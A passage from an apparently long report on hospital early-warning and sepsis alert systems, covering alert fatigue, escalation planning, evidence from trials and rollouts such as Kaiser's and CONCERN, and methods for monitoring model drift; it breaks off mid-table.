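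A hospital can also combine designs. With the two thresholds in the example, the rapid response team would get the 2.2 highest-risk alerts a day, and bedside nurses would handle the other 3.8.

### How clinicians respond to alerts

Clinicians dismiss many alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which they ignored or overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, but those figures cover decision support in general. Dismissal rates for deterioration alerts also vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

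*Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied respiratory patients in Nottingham, England, outside office hours. Only 6.5% of 8,971 scores of 5 or more led to an urgent medical review. Experienced nurses screened the alerts, and many patients probably had a treatment plan already, so the other 93.5% were not all mistakes. The reviews changed the patient's treatment 58% of the time, but only 38% when the score was exactly 5.

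At the high end, clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals recorded an evaluation for 89% of TREWS sepsis alerts between 2018 and 2020. But among 2,463 patients who had sepsis, received a long course of antibiotics and had a prompt evaluation, clinicians dismissed 712 alerts (29%). Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms, which is when a warning could help most.

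Clinicians sometimes have good reason to dismiss an alert. Those interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed Epic's alerts when they disagreed with them, were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, had urgent work to finish or were not on the patient's main team. A better threshold would help only with the disagreements. The other reasons require changing when the alert appears and who gets it.

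Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many alerts. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital about a rule-based sepsis alert that appeared whenever they opened a qualifying patient's chart. Of the 80 who knew about the alert, 50 said it fired too often and caused fatigue, and 36 did not know how to suppress it. The alert's menu did not show which choices would stop it from returning. Only 14% of the trainees invited took part, and annoyed users may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of the alert's faults than of how many doctors they bothered.

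Alert fatigue also depends on how busy the hospital is. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The study notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. A threshold that works in a quiet month may be too low during a winter surge.

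It is less clear whether explaining a score helps. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff opinions, some professionals said their distrust came partly from not being able to see how the algorithms worked. Staff valued predictions more when the alert came with specific actions. These findings are about trust, and a clinician who trusts a model more may also follow it when it is wrong. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, a hospital would have to compare how often clinicians accept correct and incorrect alerts with and without explanations.

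### Patients who trigger no alert

Automation bias could also harm patients whom the model doesn't flag. This matters because, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, common early warning scores often detect fewer than 25% of deterioration events, and clinicians often notice subtle signs first.

Nurses in the Nottingham study still used their own judgment alongside NEWS2. Of 687 urgent reviews, 101 (15%) were for patients with a score below 5, and these reviews changed treatment more often than reviews at exactly 5. Nurses were also much more likely to request a review when a patient's oxygen needs were rising, a trend the score leaves out. But the study had no comparison period without the score, so it cannot show whether they would otherwise have called for help more often.

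Studies that compare flagged with unflagged patients can overstate an alert's benefit if unflagged patients do worse because they receive less attention when no alert comes. This could have affected the results when Gallo and colleagues compared Stanford patients just above the threshold with those just below it.

A hospital can measure how alerts affect the care of patients the model does not flag by comparing the silent run with the period after launch. In both periods, it can record how often nurses check these patients, how often they call for help, and how long the patients who deteriorate wait for it. At the lower threshold, the example hospital would miss about 292 deteriorating patients a year, enough to reveal a large change in delays. As a safeguard, Kaiser kept every normal way of calling for help in place during its pilot.

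### What to settle before going live

| Subject | What the hospital must decide | How a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Which service answers for each alert, including at shift changes and after transfers | Ask a night nurse who is responsible for a patient who left intensive care an hour ago |
| Workload limit | The most alerts staff can handle per day, and who may change the threshold | Compare the limit with the silent run's busiest days |
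| Escalation rule | Who acts, how quickly, and who gets the alert next if nobody responds | Send a test alert at 3 a.m. and time the response |
| Training | What the score means, what it misses and how to stop repeats | Compare the training list with this week's staff schedule |
| Downtime | How staff learn that scores have stopped, and what they do until the scores return | Disconnect the data feed in a rehearsal |
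| Treatment limits | Which of these patients trigger alerts, and what response they should get | Review alerts for patients with such orders |

Soon after Kaiser launched its system, an alert came for a patient who had just moved from intensive care to a ward, and the team found that no rule specified which physicians were responsible. Kaiser eventually gave the whole process to its hospitalists, physicians who specialize in inpatient care, working with a rapid response nurse. It also gave alerts lower priority than cardiac arrests and ordinary rapid response calls. For two weeks before launch, programmers had phoned selected physicians about each alert to show them what kinds of patients would trigger one.

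A written escalation rule does not ensure that staff will follow it. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports that staff at one hospital had fully followed the protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events. Paperwork can make a protocol harder to follow. Kaiser's first form was a long checklist that physicians found redundant, and it took more than 30 revisions to reduce it to a short note on the main risk and the plan. In Toronto, staff took vital signs every four hours after an alert, as the pathway required, for an average of 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% about a year later. St. Michael's trains every new nurse on the ward and covers CHARTwatch in the monthly orientation for residents.

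CHARTwatch was online more than 99% of the time in its first year, but it could still have been down for up to 88 hours. If a data update fails, the software can use data up to three hours old. The project team gets an automatic email when any part of the system fails and has prepared messages to tell clinicians when an outage begins and ends.

Treatment limits affect workload and patient care. In Birmingham, 13% of inpatients had an order not to attempt resuscitation, and these patients accounted for 88% of deaths outside intensive care. Stanford excluded patients receiving only comfort care from its alerts, and the Ottawa plan excluded anyone with a limit on treatment. The Ottawa rule is simple but leaves out people who have declined only resuscitation and may still want antibiotics or intensive care. A hospital should therefore record each patient's decision about each treatment separately.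 For a patient who wants only comfort care, the right response to a rising score may be a visit from the palliative care team. St. Michael's sends its palliative care team a daily list of newly high-risk patients, and the team asks each patient's physician whether a consultation would help.

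## Showing that the alerts help patients

Even after a hospital has set its threshold and named its responders, it does not know whether the alerts will help patients. Accuracy studies only compare scores with what later happened. To measure benefit, a study must compare patients whose staff received alerts with similar patients whose staff did not, and few studies do this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of sepsis alerts in emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured any effect on treatment or outcomes.

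### Why an accurate alert may change nothing

The model in the earlier example correctly flags 24 deteriorating patients in every 1,000 admissions. Suppose staff are already treating 12 of them when the alert arrives, and the alert comes too late for another 3. Suppose 3 more get no new treatment, because a clinician dismisses the alert or because no treatment would change the course of the illness. That leaves 6 patients who get treatment earlier. If earlier treatment saves one in six, the 24 correct alerts save one life, but the model's sensitivity and PPV would be the same if the alerts saved nobody.

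The numbers are invented, but hospitals have seen each of these losses. At Michigan, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model predicted sepsis no better than chance before clinicians suspected it. In Birmingham, most patients who died outside intensive care had do-not-resuscitate orders, and a faster response would not have saved some of them.

Staff may also ignore the alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) cites a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which frontline nurses largely ignored an automated National Early Warning Score (NEWS), and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

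### What each study design leaves open

The table ranks four common designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Comparison | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same wards before and after launch | Anything else that changed, such as staffing, treatments or the mix of patients |
| Matched controls or comparison wards | Patients with alerts and similar patients without them | Differences that the record does not capture; groups already on different trends |
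| Staggered rollout | Hospitals that start on different dates, each compared with itself and with those still waiting | Managers may choose the order; other improvements may arrive with the alerts |
| Cluster randomized trial | Wards or hospitals that a lottery assigns to alerts or usual care | Patients and staff move between wards; a small number of wards may be unequal by chance |

A staggered rollout becomes a randomized trial if a lottery sets the starting order. Researchers can also randomize individual patients, which makes the groups more alike. But the same nurse may then care for patients with and without alerts, and what she learns from one group can change how she treats the other.

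### Before-and-after results

Subbe and colleagues counted 173 deaths among 2,139 patients before a British hospital automated its notifications, and 147 among 2,263 afterward. The death rate fell from 8.1% to 6.5%, a relative risk of 0.80 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.65 to 0.99). More notifications also led to treatment with fluids, antibiotics and drugs that open the airways, so the alerts could plausibly have improved survival. But the study had no comparison wards without the system over the same months, and hospital death rates often fall anyway. Escobar cites research on rapid response systems in 292 Australian hospitals, where mortality was already improving before the hospitals introduced them.

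The largest recent result has the same weakness. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 of its hospitals began sending Epic Deterioration Index alerts directly to rapid response teams. The study, published in *NEJM AI*, covered 23,132 patients. The teams saw 37.5% of patients after the change, up from 25.3% before.

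After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports this as an 18% reduction in mortality, but when deaths are this common, the risk of death falls by noticeably less than the odds. A death rate of 23.1% means odds of 0.30. Reducing those odds by 18% gives 0.246, which is a death rate of 19.8%. After adjustment, the risk therefore fell by about 14%, or 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points before adjustment.

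With so many patients, bias is a bigger concern than chance. The study defined high-risk patients as those who scored above 60, the threshold for a red alert. If nurses charted more thoroughly once the alerts began, patients who were less ill might have crossed 60, and the group's death rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no one. A hospital can check for this by comparing the share of admissions above 60 before and after the alerts began.

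The program began with a pilot in May 2023 and tests at three more hospitals later that year, and leaders adjusted it as they went, according to Becker's Hospital Review. RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, the alerts and the automatic notifications, so a hospital that buys only the index can't assume it will get the same result.

### Comparison wards and staggered rollouts

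The CHARTwatch study shows how much a comparison group can change the conclusion. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the study covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine at the Toronto hospital, before and after the alerts began, and 8,470 to subspecialty wards that never had them. Verma and colleagues reported in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in 2024 that deaths in general medicine among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.00). News reports described this as a 26% reduction.

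But deaths also fell slightly on the wards without alerts, from 2.1% to 1.9%. Comparing the two changes (difference-in-differences) gives a relative risk of 0.79, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.24. This result is compatible with the alerts halving these deaths or increasing them by a quarter.

The choice of outcome also raises doubt because it excludes deaths among patients receiving palliative care. CHARTwatch can prompt palliative care consultations. If more dying patients received that care as a result, the number of counted deaths would fall even if no lives were saved, though the referrals may still have been good care.

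Two smaller studies used other kinds of comparison. At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just below the alert threshold with those just above it. A patient who scores 64 is nearly identical to one who scores 66, but only the second triggers an alert. The Hospitalist reports that escalations, meaning rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests, were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). This result applies only to patients near the threshold. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a nonrandomized study of 2,740 patients in which the system sent some alerts and withheld others. Patients whose alerts reached staff were significantly less likely to die.

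Kaiser Permanente's evaluation of its Advance Alert Monitor is stronger than any of these. Kaiser staggered the program's start across 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar recalculated every patient's score in the same way, which identified patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that had not yet started the program. Of 548,838 ward hospitalizations, 43,949 reached the alert threshold, 15,487 of them with the program running and 28,462 without it.

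Within 30 days of the first alert, 15.8% of patients died with the program and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for age, severity, other illnesses, the hospital and trends over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% CI 0.78 to 0.90). That works out to 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward hospitalizations (CI 1.2 to 4.8).

Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals. It chose the order of the other 16 for operational and geographic reasons, so the hospitals that started early may have differed from those that started later. A harder problem is that Escobar found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients' care directives changed. If treatment did not change, it is unclear why patients did better. Escobar concedes that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the improvement.

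Patients who never reached the threshold provide a partial check on whether the alerts caused the improvements, since the alerts could not have helped them directly. Their risk of death hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, 95% CI 0.93 to 1.02), which is some evidence that mortality was not falling generally and that the alerts did not harm these patients by diverting staff's attention from them. However, their intensive care admissions fell by 6%, compared with 9% among patients who reached the threshold, so much of the 9% fall may not have been caused by the alerts.

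### Randomized trials

The CONCERN trial has the most striking result. Its model uses signs of worry in how nurses chart, such as extra observations and notes, so that the whole team can see what one nurse may already suspect. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomized 74 units at four hospitals (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). On 37 of them, clinicians saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. The hospitals' rules for escalating care stayed the same on all units. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

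In the analysis, there were 181 deaths in 33,024 encounters with the icon and 265 in 27,869 without it. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.644 (95% CI 0.532 to 0.778). NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. Those rates do not account for the usual-care group having more intensive care units than the icon group (12 versus 9). Applying the adjusted hazard ratio to the 0.95% rate gives one death avoided for about every 295 patients.

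The trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there a week later counted only as a transfer. This could make the icon look more effective than it was, because unexpected transfers rose where clinicians saw it. The icon group had 181 deaths and 505 transfers, compared with about 314 and 447 expected at the usual-care rates. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the 133-death difference. This is reassuring, but a count of all deaths would be better evidence.

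A second concern is that Rossetti and colleagues excluded patients who received an order against resuscitation or intubation before any of these events. If the icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders earlier, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the icon group than from the usual-care group. A reviewer should check how many patients were excluded from each group. The effect is also about twice as large as Kaiser's, even though staff were not required to respond to the icon, so the trial needs to be repeated elsewhere.

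Earlier trials of deterioration alerts found much less benefit. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* tested alerts on eight general wards between 2007 and 2011. The algorithm was good at identifying patients who would die or need intensive care, but notifying a nurse did not improve either outcome. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) instead sent alerts to the rapid response team for some of 571 patients on eight wards at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. The rate of transfer to intensive care was 17.8% with alerts and 18.2% without, and mortality did not change.

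The 2014 trial's odds ratio for transfer was 0.97, with an interval of about 0.64 to 1.49, so the trial could have missed a benefit as large as Kaiser's. It shows that a sensible algorithm and a skilled team do not guarantee a visible effect, but it does not prove that alerts are useless.

In a cluster randomized trial of a machine learning sepsis alert in Thailand, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% under usual care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points. Faster antibiotics may lead to fewer deaths, but these figures measure only how quickly patients were treated.

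*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a much larger trial, which measured deaths and tested a simple rule-based alert without machine learning. The trial introduced the alert in random order across 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted relative risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 0.85 with the alert (95% CI 0.77 to 0.93). This result is relevant to hospitals that cannot afford a complex model, since no trial of a machine learning sepsis alert has shown a mortality benefit on this scale.

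### Intensive care transfers and length of stay

Researchers at Stanford counted fewer escalations as a success, while those at Mount Sinai counted more as a success, finding that patients whose alerts reached staff were 43% more likely to have their care escalated. Both can be right. If the team treats the woman with pneumonia at noon, she may never need intensive care, but if she needs it anyway, a good alert gets her there sooner. A change in the number of transfers is therefore hard to interpret without data on deaths.

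| Study | Deaths | Intensive care | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar | Relative risk 0.84 | Relative risk 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 6.5 days with alerts, 7.2 without (survivors, unadjusted) |
| Rossetti and colleagues | Hazard ratio 0.64 | Hazard ratio 1.25 (1.09–1.43) | 6.6 days with the icon, 7.2 without |
| RWJBarnabas Health | Odds 18% lower | No significant increase | Not announced |
| Kollef and colleagues | No change | 17.8% with alerts, 18.2% without | Shorter with alerts |

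Length of stay can be misleading, because a patient who dies on the second day has a short stay. Kaiser's analysis treated death as a competing event so that early deaths did not count as early discharges. For CONCERN, Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% shorter stay, but their averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours, and their adjusted ratio of 0.914, both give 8.6%.

### What the 18% figure for TREWS measures

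CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* gives a much-quoted figure for TREWS, Bayesian Health's sepsis software. In a study of more than 764,000 encounters, sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die "when clinicians acted on" the alerts. Adams, Henry and colleagues published the study in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Its mortality analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. All five hospitals had TREWS, so the study did not compare hospitals with and without it.

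*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an adjusted difference in death rates of 3.3 percentage points (95% CI 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7% (95% CI 9.4% to 27.0%). These figures imply death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it.

A gap of that size could appear even if the software had no effect. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 12% die, and 100 have confusing symptoms, of whom 20% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 75 of the obvious cases and 25 of the confusing ones. Among the 100 confirmed patients, 14 die (9 obvious and 5 confusing). Among the other 100, 18 die (3 obvious and 15 confusing). Clinicians at these hospitals were in fact more likely to dismiss alerts for patients without typical symptoms.

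The study partly addressed this objection by excluding patients who had received antibiotics before the alert and by adjusting for how patients presented and how ill they were. Some of the problem probably remains, because a chart does not fully record what separates the obvious cases from the confusing ones, such as how a patient looked, how busy the ward was or how alert the physician was to other dangers that day. A busy ward might both confirm alerts late and give worse care for other reasons.

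The E-value is a standard measure of how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both prompt confirmation and death to explain the whole association between them. Here it is a risk ratio of about 1.8, after the existing adjustments. A risk ratio of about 1.4 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. These are moderate associations, and a busy ward or an atypical illness could plausibly produce them.

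The study is still useful evidence that prompt responses are associated with better outcomes. But the effect of installing TREWS could be smaller than 18%, because some alerts go unconfirmed and hospitals may already have had a similar system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS replaced a rule-based sepsis alert at one 285-bed hospital. A buyer should ask Bayesian Health for deaths among all patients with sepsis before and after installation, including patients whose alerts nobody confirmed.

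### Do machine learning scores help only high-risk patients?

Yesil (2026) reported in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* that complex models offer hospitals almost nothing over NEWS unless patients are already unstable. The article is based on a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that used past records of 2,080,765 encounters at 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023 to compare how well NEWS and a machine learning score predicted death within 24 hours. The study did not change any patient's care, so it cannot show whom the scores help.

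| Patients | Extra deaths correctly predicted by the machine learning score, per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 at most |
| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 |

The numbers for low-risk patients are small partly because few of them die. If 5 in 10,000 died within a day, for example, predicting 0.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients would mean catching another 18% of the deaths in that group. The measure also excludes patients who go to intensive care and survive, although deterioration alerts are supposed to find them. The comparison at Yale included these patients, and eCART clearly outperformed NEWS there.

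The gain among high-risk patients may also be worth less than it appears. Patients with a NEWS of 7 should already get an emergency assessment, so a better prediction at that point helps only if it changes what the team does, perhaps by showing which of two patients to see first. Patients whose NEWS is still low could gain the most from a warning.

The Danish result supports the narrower conclusion that a hospital that uses NEWS well should not assume a complex model will find many more of the patients about to die. Yesil recommends simplified scoring for low-risk wards and advanced models for unstable patients, but acknowledges that randomized trials are needed to show whether this improves survival.

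### How a hospital can evaluate its own rollout

A hospital that cannot start the alerts everywhere at once can compare the wards that have them with the wards still waiting. Suppose the hospital with 250 ward patients has ten similar wards. It chooses five at random, switches on their alerts in January and leaves the other five in a silent run until July. At the lower threshold, the model flags 2,190 patients a year, or about 550 in each group of wards every six months. The table shows how many of them die within 30 days of first crossing the threshold.

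| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with alerts | 15.0% | 12.0% | −3.0 points |
| Wards still silent | 15.0% | 14.0% | −1.0 point |

In a before-and-after study, the alerts would appear to have produced a 3-point improvement. Judging by the silent wards, 1 of those points would probably have come without the alerts, leaving 2. But the margin of error on that 2-point difference is about 5.8 points either way, and it would be wider after allowing for similarities among patients on the same ward. The comparison is fair, but it includes too few patients to show whether the alerts helped.

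Even a simple two-group comparison needs about 3,200 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of Kaiser's, a fall from 15% to 12.6%. This hospital would take three years to see that many. A hospital with 1,500 admissions a year would take 36 years, so it has to pool its results with others.

A hospital needs fewer patients to detect a change in treatment times than a change in deaths. Detecting a rise like the one in the Thai trial, from 60% to 68% of patients getting antibiotics within an hour, takes about 560 patients in each group. If nothing about treatment changes in the first six months, the hospital has little reason to expect fewer deaths, and it should find out why treatment hasn't changed before adding more wards.

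The weaknesses of the published studies suggest some rules for the plan, which the hospital should write before it sees any results:

- Calculate scores in the same way before and after launch, and check whether the share of patients above the threshold changes.
- Keep every patient who crosses the threshold in the analysis, including those who later receive palliative care or an order against resuscitation.
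- Count all deaths within 30 days, whatever happened first and wherever the patient died.
- Track deaths and delays among patients who triggered no alert.
- Keep a dated list of other changes, such as new staff, a new sepsis protocol or a new record system.

The hospital should also ask its ethics board early whether the plan counts as research. The boards overseeing the CONCERN trial approved it without requiring each patient's consent. Escobar notes that Kaiser did not have organizational approval to randomize individual patients, so a hospital that wants to do so should get a decision on that approval before the software is configured.

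### What regulators ask about outcomes

No regulator covered here requires a maker to show that a deterioration alert saves lives before selling it. A maker can get FDA clearance or a CE mark using studies that didn't measure the effect on patients.

The regulators have a reasonable argument for this, because benefit depends on each hospital's staff and how they respond, which the maker does not control, and a trial large enough to measure deaths could delay a useful product for years. But hospitals must then find out for themselves whether the alerts help patients, and most are too small to do that alone. Medicare's stricter test for add-on payments will require companies to show clinical improvement, but a company can still sell its software without that payment.

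## Monitoring for drift within and across hospitals

Even after a hospital has shown that its alerts help patients, they may stop helping. Laboratories change their equipment, wards take in different patients and doctors adopt new treatments. Each change can cause drift, and the model will keep producing scores that look normal. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, nobody systematically re-evaluates most clinical AI tools once they are in use.

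### What can change after launch

Sometimes only the model's inputs change. For example, the laboratory might buy a second analyzer that reports lactate under a new code. The model still reads only the old code, so it treats half of the patients tested as if nobody had ordered the test. A high lactate is as dangerous as before, so correcting the code restores the model's accuracy.

The event rate can also change. If the hospital opens a short-stay surgical unit, most of the new patients will be fairly healthy, and the share of all admissions that end in deterioration might fall from 4% to 2%. The model may still rank patients well, but its predicted risks will be too high and a larger share of its alerts will be false.

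A change in how inputs relate to events is harder to detect. If the wards start giving high-flow oxygen to patients who used to go to intensive care for it, a patient breathing 28 times a minute becomes less likely to be transferred. The model then overestimates that patient's risk, even though every input is correct. Moving the threshold won't fix this, because the error affects only some patients.

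Staff cannot easily guess which changes will affect a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 general medicine patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals upgraded to a more sensitive troponin test, the researchers detected no shift in the data. At another hospital, the number of D-dimer and BNP tests (which help diagnose blood clots and heart failure) changed, and this did cause a shift. The model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. A hospital should therefore track how often doctors order each test as well as the results.

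### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the patients, tests and treatments within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. The researchers counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6 out of 100, with at most one alert per patient per day. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is meant to be the percent chance of sepsis within six hours.

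| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 patient | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

The hospitals had canceled elective surgery, which removed many low-risk patients, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%, and the actual rate was 21%. The rest of the rise came from an increase in the number of patients with high scores.

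The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether those extra alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have identified patients in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, and it may not have suited patients with a virus. A jump in alerts is a reason to investigate a model but does not by itself prove that it has failed.

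A long review period can also hide a brief shift. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found no shift across the pandemic months combined, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A hospital that checks its model only once a year could miss a change that overwhelmed its nurses for a month.

### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital can have the same effect as drift. The table holds sensitivity at 60% and specificity at 90% across hospitals with different rates of deterioration.

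| Deterioration rate | Alerts per 1,000 admissions | Correct alerts | PPV | Alerts per patient detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 140 | 48 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 4% | 120 | 24 | 20% | 5 |
| 2% | 110 | 12 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 1% | 105 | 6 | 6% | 17.5 |

When the deterioration rate falls from 4% to 2%, the positive predictive value (PPV) nearly halves, but the number of alerts falls only from 120 to 110. A hospital that counts alerts without checking whether those patients deteriorated would hardly notice the drop in PPV.

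In practice, sensitivity and specificity differ between hospitals too. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, multiple health conditions and cancer were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. Nine hospitals are too few to show which of these characteristics matters most, since they probably tend to occur together.

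Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the second version of the model.

| | Sepsis rate | Share of sepsis starting in the emergency department | AUROC | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 20% |

A low sepsis rate reduces PPV, but at MetroHealth the model's higher specificity offset most of that reduction. With Oregon's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been only about 8%. Wong and colleagues think the model detects sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when it begins during a long, complicated stay.

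Accuracy can also vary within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services at a single institution. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Some of that gap may reflect differences in patient numbers, since smaller groups produce fewer significant results. Lactate was the only variable consistently associated with sepsis in all nine services. A hospital that moves a model from its emergency department to its wards should retest it there.

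In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the average AUROC by 0.04 for both groups. However, the more community data the researchers used to tune a model, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. A health system that retrains a shared model for its smaller hospitals should check that the model's predictions have not become worse for patients at its largest ones.

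### How to run the checks

Each check compares current data with a baseline. The silent run is the best baseline, because alerts had not yet affected anyone's care.

**Missing data.** Every day, software calculates the share of patients with no value for each input and counts the impossible values and the scores produced. In the lactate example, the share of patients with no result rises from its normal 70% to 85% after the laboratory adds the new code. With 50 admissions a day, a rise that large could be chance on a single day but not over a week. These figures should be separate for each ward, since the hospital's total can hide a fault on one small ward.

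**Population stability index (PSI).** This number measures how far the distribution of an input or a score has moved:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the share of patients in group i at baseline, aᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. An analyst divides the values into groups, counting "missing" as a group, calculates the expression for each group and adds up the results. An index of zero means the shares have not changed.

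| Lactate, mmol/L | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No result | 70% | 85% | 0.029 |
| Below 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| 2 to 4 | 8% | 4% | 0.028 |
| Above 4 | 2% | 1% | 0.007 |
| Total | | | 0.133 |

The index is common in finance, and its usual cutoffs may not suit a hospital. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) describes a stock-ranking system in which an index above 0.20 calls for a review and one above 0.50 is treated as critical. The lactate fault would fall below both cutoffs, even though the model had lost half of its lactate results. A hospital can set a better cutoff by calculating the index for each ordinary week of the silent run and investigating any later week with an index higher than all of those.

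Small numbers of patients inflate the index. If the baseline is large and nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of about (number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of current patients), which is 0.09 for ten groups and 100 patients. If a group is empty, the logarithm is undefined, and the analyst should merge that group with a neighboring one.

Neither check requires knowing which patients deteriorated. Subasri and colleagues used a more complex check with the same advantage. It tests whether the model's outputs for recent patients differ from those for earlier ones. They ran it on a 14-day moving window, partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

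The **observed-to-expected ratio** is the number of actual events divided by the sum of all patients' predicted risks. Suppose the predicted risks for a month's 1,520 admissions add up to 61 events, and 79 patients deteriorate. The ratio is 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 1.6, so one month is not enough to be sure that the true ratio is above 1. If the ratio stays at 1.3 for three months, the interval narrows to about 1.1 to 1.5. For a score that isn't a probability, such as NEWS, the hospital can use the event rate at each score during the silent run as the predicted risk.

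Overestimates and underestimates of risk can cancel out, giving a ratio of observed to predicted events of 1.0. The analyst therefore also groups patients by predicted risk and makes a calibration plot, which shows each group's observed rate of deterioration against its predicted rate. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events |
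|---|---|---|---|
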